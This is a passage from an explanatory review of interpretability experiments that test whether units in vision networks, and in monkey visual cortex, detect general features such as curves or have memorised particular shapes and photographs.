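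To test the family claim, the team rotated photographs that activate one curve unit. Its activation fell gradually as the image turned, and the unit for the next orientation became active. Each unit's tuning curve had a single peak. Curve units in the two preceding layers also respond weakly to curves 180° from their preferred orientation, but the units in 3b do not. When the team plotted all ten tuning curves around a circle, they found two large gaps near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves in two quite different directions, cover some of the missing orientations.

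### A unit that responds to the tops of cups

The next layer, 4a, contains units for spirals, for object boundaries and for the first three-dimensional shapes. When tested with drawn curves, one of them, 4a:406, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other orientations. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. From that angle a round rim forms an ellipse, which curves in several directions, and this probably explains the extra responses. The team decided that the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

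As with Conv2-113, photographs showed that the description suggested by drawn shapes needed correcting. The team used 4a:406 to argue that interpretation is partly subjective. They wrote that abstract shapes and real-world objects are distinct in most layers, but that 4a is the transition between them, where a researcher has to make a judgement call.

A unit that responds to cups and pans could reasonably be called "tilted circle" or "top of a cup", but the choice is only partly a matter of judgement because the names imply different responses to other things. A tilted-circle detector should respond to a drum, a well or a bare ellipse on a blank background, while a unit that has memorised cups and pans should not. The case for cups comes from photographs, in which a tilted rim nearly always belongs to some kind of vessel. Testing the unit on drawings of rims alone would settle much of the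 question, and the name would then matter less.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Every test described so far uses a finite set of images, so Mollon's warning about untried stimuli applies to all of them. Lettvin and colleagues had proposed instead studying the cells that supply a fibre's input. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every connection into a neuron.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced the curve units back through a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in the network. Filters near the input respond to edges at particular orientations. Later units combine edges into lines, and lines into early curve detectors. The curve units in layer 3b then combine lines with early curves.

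Olah and colleagues describe the last step, in which a 3a unit connects to a 3b unit through 25 weights, one for each position in a five-by-five window. If both units respond to curves at similar orientations, the large positive weights form an arc in the shape of the preferred curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. A curve detected in 3a therefore raises the 3b unit's weighted sum if it lies along the arc and is aligned with it. If the 3a unit responds to curves facing the opposite way, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the 3b unit's preferred orientation.

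A much smaller circuit shows how such weights produce a curve detector. Suppose a unit responds to arches and has three inputs, which look for a rising line on the left, a level line in the centre and a falling line on the right. Each input is 1 if the line has the right slope, 0.2 if it is 45° off and 0 if it is 90° off. The unit adds its inputs and subtracts 1:

| Drawing | Left | Centre | Right | Activation |
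| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Angle like a pitched roof | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Level line | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Upside-down arch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit's weak responses to angles and straight lines follow from how it works, so they aren't evidence of a second function. If the unit had negative weights for opposing curves, as in InceptionV1, the last row would fall below zero, as it did for photographs.

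The table also shows why weights can support generality in a way that no list of stimuli can. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the arch belongs to a clock or a croissant. If we know how the three inputs respond to an image, we know how the unit responds, even if nobody has tested that image. A unit that fired only for clocks would need substantial weights from inputs that respond to numerals or hands. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause like this in the weights of the curve units.

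They also admit that there are many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. A hundred inputs that each contribute 1 have the same effect as a single input that contributes 100, so a rare second function could be spread across the small weights. The argument also depends on the earlier units, because, as Olah points out in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, weights are only understandable if the neurons they connect are. If the "early curve" units in 3a had memorised the rims of cups, the 3b units would inherit the limitation, and the weights between the two layers would look the same. The remedy is to trace the circuit back to the pixels, which is practical here because there are few layers in between.

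*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used weights in a different way, on a circle-detecting unit called conv4:53. The method removes weights from the network while preserving the unit's responses to a chosen set of images. Different weights remained for arcs at different rotations, but the same weights remained for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. We'd expect this from a unit that assembles circles out of arcs. If it had stored large and small circles as separate templates, the two sizes would probably have needed different weights. In a control using images of terriers and metal cylinders, random halves of the set needed the same weights, so the method doesn't produce a separation every time a set of images is split in two.

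Similar circuits appear in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, although they call their evidence for universality anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced a transformer's feature for the upper half of a curve and found the same progression, with line features combining into a simple curve feature, which combines with more lines to form the complex one. Networks with such different designs would be unlikely to build curve features the same way if the method depended on how one of them had stored particular objects.

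### Rebuilding the units by hand

The team tested their description of the circuit's 50,000 parameters by rebuilding the circuit from scratch, because a convincing description can still leave out something essential. They wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, ending in a set of curve detectors. The program could be short because the units come in rotated copies. Rotating the weights for one orientation gives the others, which reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

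*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-built units with the natural ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond in roughly the same way across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built units weren't trained on photographs, so they can't have memorised any.

The match alone doesn't prove that the natural units haven't memorised anything, since a template unit and a true curvature unit can have identical tuning curves. It is stronger evidence because the team had already found the same algorithm in InceptionV1's weights, and the hand-built version shows that this algorithm is enough to produce the responses. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called being able to write weights by hand "a very high standard" for understanding a system.

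The hand-built units lack the natural units' tolerance of different colours and textures, so the rebuilt circuit explains least about the part of the original that makes curve units general in this respect. Comparing responses to drawn curves also couldn't reveal a second function in the natural units. If a natural unit also responded to dog snouts, its hand-built counterpart would still match it on every curve.

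Putting the hand-built units into InceptionV1 and running it on photographs is a broader test. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, reports that the team did this and mostly recovered the network's original performance. A specialist in language models wrote the list and warns that its section on images may contain errors. The list includes two unfinished tasks for the curve circuit, writing detectors by hand that also handle colour and applying causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces activations that should be irrelevant according to the explanation and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. It would be harder with photographs than with text because it needs precisely controlled inputs.

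### The missing curve detectors

The family of ten units has gaps, so InceptionV1 might lack detectors for some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders, which can find features that a network has spread over several units. Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of five early layers, on activations from ten positions in every ImageNet training photograph, and then tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves the OpenAI team had used.

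Some of the features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations for which no single unit had a clean response. The network could therefore detect these curves, but a search that examined one unit at a time would miss them.

The autoencoder split one of the double curve units into three main features, a detector for each of its two curves and a feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more with a stronger penalty on activity, which pushes an autoencoder to use fewer features at once. As the penalty increased, the combined feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the view that the unit combines two separate curve detectors. It also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

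Unit 3b:376 responds to object boundaries, and does so more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into two features at the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. An experimenter testing the unit's invariance to texture would find that texture matters and might conclude that the unit doesn't detect boundaries in general. But the network may still contain a general boundary feature, which shares the unit with a more specialised one.

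Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and presents examples without measuring how typical they are. The curve features are the best-supported examples because Gorton tested them on drawn curves, independently of the photographs used in training.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the units and Gorton's features are fragments of something larger. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction in the space of activations, so it needs many features to cover all orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a version whose features are blocks of several directions. A single block with 16 dimensions remained active for curves at every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through an angle θ, the block's contribution to the layer's activations traced a closed loop, which they decomposed into waves:

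m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (u_k cos kθ + v_k sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here m₀ is the average, and the vectors u_k and v_k give the size and direction of each wave. The first wave repeats every 360° and accounted for 59% of the variance. The second, which repeats every 180°, accounted for 18%, and the third for 12%.

A representation like this can produce narrow tuning curves. A unit that used only the first wave would fall to half its peak activation 60° from its preferred orientation, while a unit that added the first three waves in equal amounts would do so at about 29°. A unit that relied on the second wave would respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some curve units do so.

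The closed loop is expected, because a drawing rotated through 360° returns to its starting position and produces the same activations again. The stronger evidence is that one block covers every orientation and that three waves capture 89% of its variance, a concentration far from what the researchers' random baseline produced. If the researchers are right, the ten units are only particular ways of reading the block, so an experimenter testing whether InceptionV1 has a general representation of curves should test the whole block. Their sweep varied the orientation of the curves, so the block still needs to be tested on fill, colour and unfamiliar shapes before it can be called general.

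## Testing with shapes the network never saw in training

Madan and colleagues tested a network on a car from a new side, but the network had seen that car in training. A unit suspected of memorising shapes needs a harder test, using a kind of shape that never appeared in training.

The experimenter has to change the shape while keeping the property of interest, as with the croissant in the earlier example. Changing only the colour or fill of a familiar shape isn't enough, because a unit that has memorised the outline of a cup rim may respond to that outline in any colour.

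### New examples and new families

A new shape can belong to a category the network saw in training or to a new category. *Learning Decomposed Visibility for Efficient Active Exploration of Cluttered Scenes* (2026) tests these cases separately. One set of test scenes contains objects from familiar categories, each stretched by different amounts along its three axes. Another contains bowls and mugs, two categories left out of training, which add a concave interior and a handle. Both sets have about as many objects hidden from view as the training scenes, so hidden objects are unlikely to explain a drop in performance.

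A stretched can is still close to a can, so a neuron that has memorised specific cans could pass the stretching test if it also responds to similar shapes. A mug is a better test, but only if nothing in the training set had a similar handle. This is hard to guarantee for a network trained on ImageNet, because most everyday shapes appear somewhere in its more than one million photographs. Researchers who want to be certain that a family of shapes is new to the network usually train one from scratch on shapes they have drawn themselves.

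### Inside or outside a closed curve

In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2021), Villalobos, Štih and colleagues did this with a task that has an exact answer. The network receives a black-and-white image of one closed curve that never crosses or touches itself, and has to label each pixel not on the curve as inside or outside it. The images have no texture, colour or recognisable objects that could reveal the answer.

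A network can't solve this task by storing every possible curve. The researchers calculated that a 31 × 31 image allows more than 10^47 such curves, even if none may touch the border. Each of their training sets had 95,000 images. To estimate the number of curves, they started from known counts of closed loops on a grid of points and enlarged each loop into a valid curve. This method misses some valid curves, so the true number is higher.

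This rules out a complete lookup table, but a network could still memorise in a more limited way, by learning features that give the right answer for the curves in its training set and the wrong answer for others.

Two simple algorithms work for every curve. The grid below shows a small L-shaped curve (■), with "in" for the pixels inside it:

| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
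| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | ■ | ■ | ■ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | ■ | in | ■ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | ■ | in | ■ | ■ | ■ | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | ■ | in | in | in | ■ | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers come from the colouring method. It starts by marking all the border pixels as outside (step 0). At each later step, it marks any pixel that touches an outside pixel, even diagonally, unless the pixel is on the curve. Here it marks three pixels at step 1 and one more, in the corner of the L, at step 2. Nothing changes after that, so the unmarked pixels must be inside.

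The other algorithm draws a straight line from a pixel to the edge of the image and counts how often the line crosses the curve. Each crossing leads from inside to outside or back, so an odd count means that the pixel is inside. The difficulty is that a line can run along part of the curve and leave it on the side it came from, which isn't a crossing. For a horizontal line to the right, Villalobos and colleagues solve this by counting only the curve pixels that have another curve pixel directly below them. If X is 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, the pixel in row i and column j of an image N pixels wide is inside when

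Σ X(i, k) · X(i + 1, k), for k from j to N, is odd.

Three pixels from the grid show how this works:

| Starting pixel | Curve pixels on the line | Those with a curve pixel below | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 4, column 3 | Columns 4, 5, 6 | 1 (column 6) | Inside |
| Row 4, column 1 | Columns 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 (columns 2 and 6) | Outside |
| Row 2, column 1 | Columns 2, 3, 4 | 2 (columns 2 and 4) | Outside |

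In the last case, the line runs along the top of the L. It meets the curve once, so simply counting how often they meet would wrongly classify the pixel as inside.

Both algorithms fit in small networks. For the line method, the number of layers that add up the pixels grows only with the logarithm of the image's width, and two more layers determine whether the total is odd. The colouring method needs a single 3 × 3 filter in a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The researchers worked out weights by hand that solved every curve in their datasets, so if a trained network of this kind fails, it isn't because the network is too small.

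### What the networks learned

The researchers wrote programs that draw three families of curve in images of up to 42 × 42 pixels. "Polar" curves join points around a centre with straight lines, "spirals" follow a winding path, and "digs" are rectangles with up to ten slots cut into them. Each test curve differed from every training curve in the position of at least a quarter of its pixels. The network's labelling of an image counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

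After training on polar curves, three kinds of network scored close to 100% on new curves from that family: a convolutional network with widely spaced filters, a popular medical-imaging network called U-Net, and a two-layer recurrent network. They had generalised by the usual standard of machine learning, since they did well on images they hadn't been trained on, but they failed on other families. Training on polar curves and spirals together didn't reliably help with digs, and for two architectures it gave worse results than training on polar curves alone.

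Networks designed for photographs did no better. The researchers retrained the last layer of one of them, DeepLabv3+, on polar curves and spirals. It then labelled 36.58% of images from those families correctly, but only 2.18% of the digs.

A network can fail on new shapes even when they come from the same family as its training shapes. Networks trained on polar curves with few corners failed on polar curves with more corners, but those trained on curves with up to 24 corners succeeded on all the polar test sets.

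To find out why the networks failed, the researchers looked at the nine test images that most strongly activated each unit in the network with widely spaced filters. One unit in the second layer responded to close parallel lines, and one in the sixth responded to the gap at the centre of a spiral. The sixth-layer unit hasn't memorised a particular spiral, since it responds to new ones, but it is useful only for curves with that kind of gap. Nine images are weak evidence about what a unit detects, but the conclusion is more convincing here because the whole network also failed on curves without these features.

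The recurrent network gave more direct evidence because its output after each step can be compared with the colouring method. After training on polar curves and spirals, it had learned to expand a region but not to stop at the curve. It correctly spread the outside region inwards from the border, but it also spread outwards from the curve in both directions.

### Learning the colouring routine from small images

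A recurrent network needs many steps to colour a large image, and training becomes difficult when the error has to pass back through all of them. Villalobos and colleagues therefore trained recurrent networks on small images, which need fewer steps, and then ran them for more steps on large ones. They trained the networks on a new family of curves, made by a random walk, in sizes from 8 × 8 to 42 × 42 pixels, and tested them on the original polar curves, spirals and digs.

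The best training image size was 18 × 18 for the two-layer network and 14 × 14 for a simpler recurrent network. At these sizes, both networks labelled at least 80% of the images in every test family correctly. After training on large images from the same random-walk family, the two-layer network labelled fewer than 40% of the spirals and digs correctly. Since the training family was the same, the improvement came from the smaller images and the shorter training runs they allow.

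The two-layer network's output at successive steps now matched the colouring routine, with the outside region growing from the border and stopping at the curve. The match wasn't perfect. A flawless routine would solve every image given enough steps, but the network still failed on some, and running it for more than 60 steps brought no further improvement.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the simpler network one step of the routine at a time. For a single pixel, a version of the step that ignores diagonal neighbours depends on six yes-or-no values: whether the pixel is on the curve, and whether it and each of its four nearest neighbours already count as outside. Six such values give 2⁶, or 64, possible cases. Training succeeded from only about 40% of random starting weights, but a network that had learned the step from fewer than 1,000 examples could solve more than 99% of the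 images in any of the families.

This complicates the contrast between memorising and computing a rule. A network could easily memorise all 64 cases, and it would then have the general solution, because every curve presents it with the same 64 cases. Memorising pieces works for new shapes only if the pieces are small enough to make up every new shape, and stored spirals are too large for that.

### Outlines, filled shapes and the choice of family

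An earlier experiment shows that an unfamiliar shape isn't always a demanding test. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016), in *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, trained GoogLeNet from scratch to tell horizontal shapes from vertical ones. They repeated each experiment with ten different sets of training images:

| Training shapes | Test shapes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filled rectangles | Filled ellipses | Nearly perfect with about 100 training images per class |
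| Rectangle outlines | Filled rectangles | Much worse, and still erratic with more training images |
| Rectangle and ellipse outlines | Filled rectangles | Slightly better |
| Random outlines | Filled rectangles | Better still |

The network did well on filled ellipses, which it had never seen, but not on outlined rectangles, even though it was trained on filled ones. Pixel overlap makes this less surprising. The largest ellipse that fits in a rectangle covers about 79% of its area, so a network that only compared images with stored rectangles would also do well on filled ellipses. An outline shares far fewer pixels with a filled shape. Whether a shape is filled is a nuisance factor here, as it was for the V4 neurons, but the network had no chance to learn that it doesn't matter.

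The last row suggests that variety in training helps a network ignore the rendering, but the benefit had limits. Stabinger and colleagues also took networks trained on random outlines and tested them on shapes whose texture ran at right angles to the shape itself. With more training images, accuracy ranged from perfect to no better than guessing, and nothing during training indicated which networks would succeed.

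### Recent tests with held-out families

Recent studies often leave each family of shapes out of training in turn, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of test shape. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) used ten versions of a task in which the network decides whether two shapes are the same. Each version used a different kind of shape, such as arrows, irregular polygons or lines.

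With ordinary training on all ten versions, small convolutional networks stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing on most of them, even with familiar kinds of shape. The researchers then used the same images with a different training method, meta-learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that work well on all the tasks at once. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that work well after a small training step on each task:

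minimise Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)), summed over tasks t,

where Lₜ is the error on task t and α sets the size of the step. A six-layer network trained in this way was almost perfect on familiar kinds of shape. When the researchers left one kind out of training, it scored about 95% on that kind in all but three cases (arrows, lines and scrambled shapes). Even on lines, the hardest, it did better than guessing.

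This is strong evidence that the same architecture can learn either a narrow solution or a broad one, depending on how it is trained. But the method adapts the network using four to ten labelled examples before it answers. If the held-out tests kept this step, as seems likely, the network had seen a few of the new shapes before it was scored. The result would then show that the network adapts quickly to new shapes, which is a weaker claim than that it can handle them without adapting.

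*ChannelFlow-Tools* (2025) used the same design for networks that predict how a fluid flows past an obstacle. Each network was trained on five families of obstacle and tested on the sixth. Every network made larger errors on every unfamiliar family than on familiar ones. The error was largest for the torus and smallest for the sphere, although only eight test scenes contained spheres. Holding out a single family could therefore have revealed a large failure or a small one, depending on which family was chosen.

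The variety of the training shapes matters too. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested whether a network could reconstruct images of pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, that it had never seen. Its reconstructions became clearly worse when the researchers left six of the twelve shapes out of training, but they were still better than those of a comparison network that had missed only one. A failure on a new family of shapes may therefore partly reflect narrow training, and the same design might do better with more varied shapes.

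Tests with unfamiliar shapes also need a control. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) gave networks with random weights puzzles about sequences of shapes, and adjusted the weights using only the puzzle being solved. The networks averaged 58% correct, against 25% for guessing. They hadn't been trained on any earlier shapes, so success on new shapes doesn't necessarily show that training has produced a general detector.

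### Do memorising networks compare images with templates?

The template formula in the first section assumes that a memoriser's response depends on the distance between a new image and the nearest stored one. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested a related idea on whole networks. They gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, so that a network could learn the labels only by memorising them. They then trained 20 networks on these labels, each from different starting weights.

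The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs, but on new ones they disagreed more as training went on, even as they grew more confident. If they had all given each new photograph the label of the nearest training photograph, and had measured distance in the same way, they would have agreed on the new ones too. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on both the training photographs and the new ones.

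The experiment doesn't exclude templates, since each network could have its own measure of distance. But it does mean experimenters can't assume that two memorisers will fail on the same unfamiliar shapes. An extra check is to train several networks from different starting weights and compare their answers on a held-out family of shapes. Wide disagreement would suggest that most of them haven't learned the general rule. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they have, because they could all have learned the same shortcut.

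Nor did the networks fill in a table one entry at a time. If they stored every photograph separately, each would need the same number of presentations however many others there were. Attri and Guth found that the number of presentations needed to reach 95% accuracy on n training photographs was roughly

t(n) = a + b/n.

For random labels, a was about 34.7 and b about 75,000. The formula gives about 59 presentations of each photograph in a set of 3,125, but only about 36 in a set of 50,000. A larger set normally means more weight updates in each pass through the data, but the number of presentations also fell when the researchers kept the updates per pass about constant. They don't yet know why adding unrelated photographs reduces the number.

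### Looking for units that memorised a single photograph

Held-out families test whether a network has memorised kinds of shape. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) introduced UnitMem, a score meant to measure whether a single unit has memorised an individual training photograph. They applied it mainly to self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels, often by producing similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph.

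For each training photograph, they make ten randomly altered copies, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and average the unit's activation over them. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the mean for all the other photographs, the score is

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

The score is 0 if every photograph activates the unit equally and 1 if only one photograph activates it at all. They interpret a high score as memorisation of that photograph. But a general detector can also score highly if its feature is rare. Suppose a unit's activation is either 10 or 0, and we test it on 100 photographs:

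| Photographs that activate the unit | μ_max | μ_rest | UnitMem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 10 | 4.95 | 0.34 |

A perfect circle detector would score 0.92 if five of the photographs contained circles, and so would a unit that had memorised cups if five contained cups. The score measures how much more strongly a unit responds to some photographs than to others, but it doesn't show what causes the difference.

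Wang and colleagues found high-scoring units throughout the networks, even in the first layer, although the average score rose with depth. Unusual photographs produced higher scores than typical ones. In self-supervised networks, most units were more selective for individual photographs than for categories, while in the deeper layers of a network trained with labels, most were more selective for categories. Altering the photographs more strongly during training lowered the scores.

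They also considered whether high-scoring units might detect a common feature such as wheels. If so, the scores should fall when nearly all the test photographs contain wheels. Some units still scored very highly on sets of trucks, planes and cars, so these units weren't wheel detectors. But they could have detected something rarer, such as a striped pattern, which the experiment didn't vary.

All these scores come from training photographs, and the paper gives no matching scores for photographs the network hadn't seen. One of the paper's checks suggests that comparison is needed. The researchers chose a highly selective unit and the test photograph that activated it most strongly, then trained the unit on that photograph alone. Its score rose from 0.754 to 0.826, which shows that UnitMem increases with added memorisation. But the score was already 0.754 before the network had trained on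 the photograph, so a unit can score highly even when the photograph wasn't in the training set.

Removing units gives another reason for doubt. The researchers removed 10% of the units from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well its outputs could still be used to classify photographs from three collections:

| Units removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
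| Lowest UnitMem | 62.6% | 72.3% | 59.3% |
| Random | 56.8% | 67.1% | 53.9% |
| Highest UnitMem | 49.2% | 61.3% | 47.3% |

They take the large drop in the last row as support for UnitMem, because earlier work had found that memorisation helps self-supervised networks on new tasks. A simpler explanation is that many high-scoring units detect rare but useful features, which would also explain why removing them hurts accuracy on two collections the network never trained on.

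Testing whether training on a photograph caused a response requires an estimate of how the network would have responded without that training. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a kind of network that matches images with text, by comparing a network trained on an image and its caption with a reference network trained without that pair. A close match between image and caption isn't enough to show memorisation, because the pair may be easy to match, in which case the reference network will match it well too. This comparison is harder for single units, because a unit in one network may have no counterpart in another. A simpler check would be to mix equal numbers of training photographs and new photographs of the same kinds, and see which activate the unit most. If the top 100 photographs included about 50 of each, there would be little reason to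 think the unit had memorised particular photographs.

Networks that generate images allow another test, because they sometimes reproduce a training photograph almost exactly. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, halved the weights of the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem scores in one generator. The number of training images they could extract fell from 672 to 110, with a small loss of image quality. This links the score to real copies of training images more directly than the earlier checks do. But it isn't clear how much the choice of units mattered without a comparison that weakens the same number of random units.

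*Finding NeMo* (2024) did include such a comparison for a different type of generator. Switching off selected neurons reduced copying, while switching off random ones had no noticeable effect. But in *Finding DoRI* (2025), Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues could still make the network reproduce the same images by optimising its text input, which suggests that the memory of a photograph is spread across the network.

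## Letting a program search for the decisive image

Experimenters who draw their own stimuli can only test explanations that somebody has already thought of. The shapes from the V4 experiments varied in curvature and position, so Pospisil and colleagues first described AlexNet's Conv2-113 in those terms, but that description turned out to be wrong. The OpenAI team drew angles because they already suspected that straight lines might activate a curve unit. An experimenter who doesn't suspect that a unit needs a shadow beneath the curve won't think to draw curves with and without one.

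A search program measures a unit's response to each image it tries and uses the results to choose the next ones, so it doesn't need a list of objects the unit might have memorised. Ordinary feature visualisation also works this way, but it looks for the image that activates the unit most strongly, which can be the same whether the unit detects a general feature or has memorised specific objects. It is more useful to look for very different images that activate the unit equally, or for images that activate it strongly but don't fit its label.

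### Different images with the same response

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) optimise a whole batch of images at once. The program starts from noise and maximises

L = Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term adds up the unit's activations. The second favours natural-looking images, using P(x) from a separate model of photographs. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured on the activations of the layer below. A larger λ produces more varied images but lowers the unit's activation. For each unit, the researchers kept the largest λ at which the average activation stayed above 90% of its maximum.

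They rewarded the smallest distance because a high average distance doesn't guarantee variety. A complex cell, for example, responds to stripes of one orientation at any phase. If three images have a phase of 0° and three have a phase of 180°, they differ by 108° on average, and so do six images spaced evenly around the circle. But the smallest difference is 0° in the first batch and 60° in the second.

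This search would separate the two units in the earlier example of curved bands. Suppose that bands can be 0 to 10 thick and every image must produce an activation of at least 0.9:

| Images in the batch | Smallest distance, curvature unit | Smallest distance, template unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | about 3.3 | 0.2 |

The template unit has three templates, so three images can each match a different one. A fourth image has to share a template with another, so the smallest distance between images drops sharply. The curvature unit accepts any thickness, so its smallest distance shrinks only gradually as images are added. The batch therefore has to contain more images than the unit has templates. Cadena and colleagues used six images per unit, which would not be enough to identify a unit with a dozen templates.

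### Texture units and shape units

In one of the early layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the program could make the smallest distance between images 2 to 100 times larger than ordinary maximisation did, while reducing the activation by no more than 10%. The same network with random weights showed far less invariance, so most of the invariance came from training.

The images revealed two kinds of unit. One "texture" unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. One "shape" unit responded to circular features of various sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

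To measure the first kind of invariance, the researchers optimised an image twice as large as the receptive field so that every crop of it would activate the unit. This is possible if the unit responds to a grid, but not if it responds to a circle that has to be in one place. To measure the second kind, they averaged pairs of the unit's six images pixel by pixel. Averaging two shifted grids makes the grid unclear, while averaging two circles in the same place still produces something like a circle. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. The researchers therefore learned from the search, without choosing to vary position themselves, that position is a nuisance factor for some units and part of the feature for others.

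ResNet-50, another network trained on the same photographs, had almost no texture units of this kind in its early layers. So an invariance found in one network may be missing from another that classifies about equally well.

Cadena and colleagues also searched a network trained to predict the responses of V1 neurons in monkeys. They found only the invariances of the familiar simple and complex cells, and concluded that V1 neurons probably have no other major ones. That conclusion depends on the model, because a search can't find an invariance that the model didn't learn from the recordings.

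### Stretch and squeeze

Their program needs the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, which nobody can compute for a living neuron. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, developed a search that needs only the responses. It starts with a reference image x*, usually one that activates the unit very strongly, and looks for an image x that does two things:

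maximise ‖r(x) − r(x*)‖ (stretch)

minimise |a(x) − a(x*)| (squeeze)

Here a is the unit's activation, and r is the image's representation at an earlier stage, either its pixels or the activations of a layer. A generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. At each step the program makes 50 images, ranks them and uses the best 30% to choose the next 50. One image outranks another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one, so nobody has to choose how to weight activation against stretching.

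The researchers mainly studied 77 units in the last layer of ResNet50, each of which gives the score for one category, such as "cup". They compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one, which was trained on images altered slightly to make it fail.

In the adversarially trained network, stretching the pixels produced images that were farther from the reference than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The activation fell by 34% on average, but most of the images still activated the unit more strongly than 99.9% of photographs did. Rotating, shifting and resizing the reference changed the pixels less, but the most extreme of these changes reduced the activation much more. Testing only a standard list of nuisance factors would therefore have missed the changes that these units tolerate best.

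Reversing the two goals finds small changes that silence a unit. On average, a change about a quarter as large in pixel distance pushed the activation below zero. A single invariance score would not show that a unit tolerates changes in some directions better than in others.

The result also depended on which stage the program stretched. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

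To find out whether the images still looked like the right category, the researchers showed them to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 12 categories:

| | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest images | Recognised relatively poorly | Recognised about as well as photographs |
| Stretched images, overall | Harder to recognise | Easier to recognise |
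| Effect of stretching a deep layer instead of the pixels | Easier to recognise | Harder to recognise |

Judging by the strongest images alone, the adversarially trained network's "cup" unit appears to respond to much the same things as people call cups, but the stretched images show that this agreement weakens for changes in deeper layers. This weakening doesn't occur with every form of adversarial training. A version that limited the change to each pixel separately produced images that other networks trained in the same way recognised equally well or better as the stretching moved deeper.

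If an image keeps a cup unit active but no longer looks like a cup, the unit must respond to something that usually accompanies cups. Failing to find a kind of image that activates the unit is weaker evidence, because the search covers only images the generator can make. A generator trained on natural images may be unable to produce a thin outline on a blank background, so the program could miss that the unit also responds to outlines, which a researcher would find with one drawing.

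### Images evolved for face neurons

Some neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, fire more for faces than for other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for images that would drive these "face neurons" strongly without being faces. They defined a face neuron as one for which

(r_face − r_object) / (r_face + r_object) > 0.5,

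where each r is the average firing rate above baseline. If both rates are positive, the neuron has to fire more than three times as much for faces as for objects.

XDream is an evolutionary search that selects images using a neuron's firing rate, recorded live. The evolved images drove face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above baseline for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its evolved images.

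People then judged 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that preferred objects. Two of the six experiments asked directly about faces:

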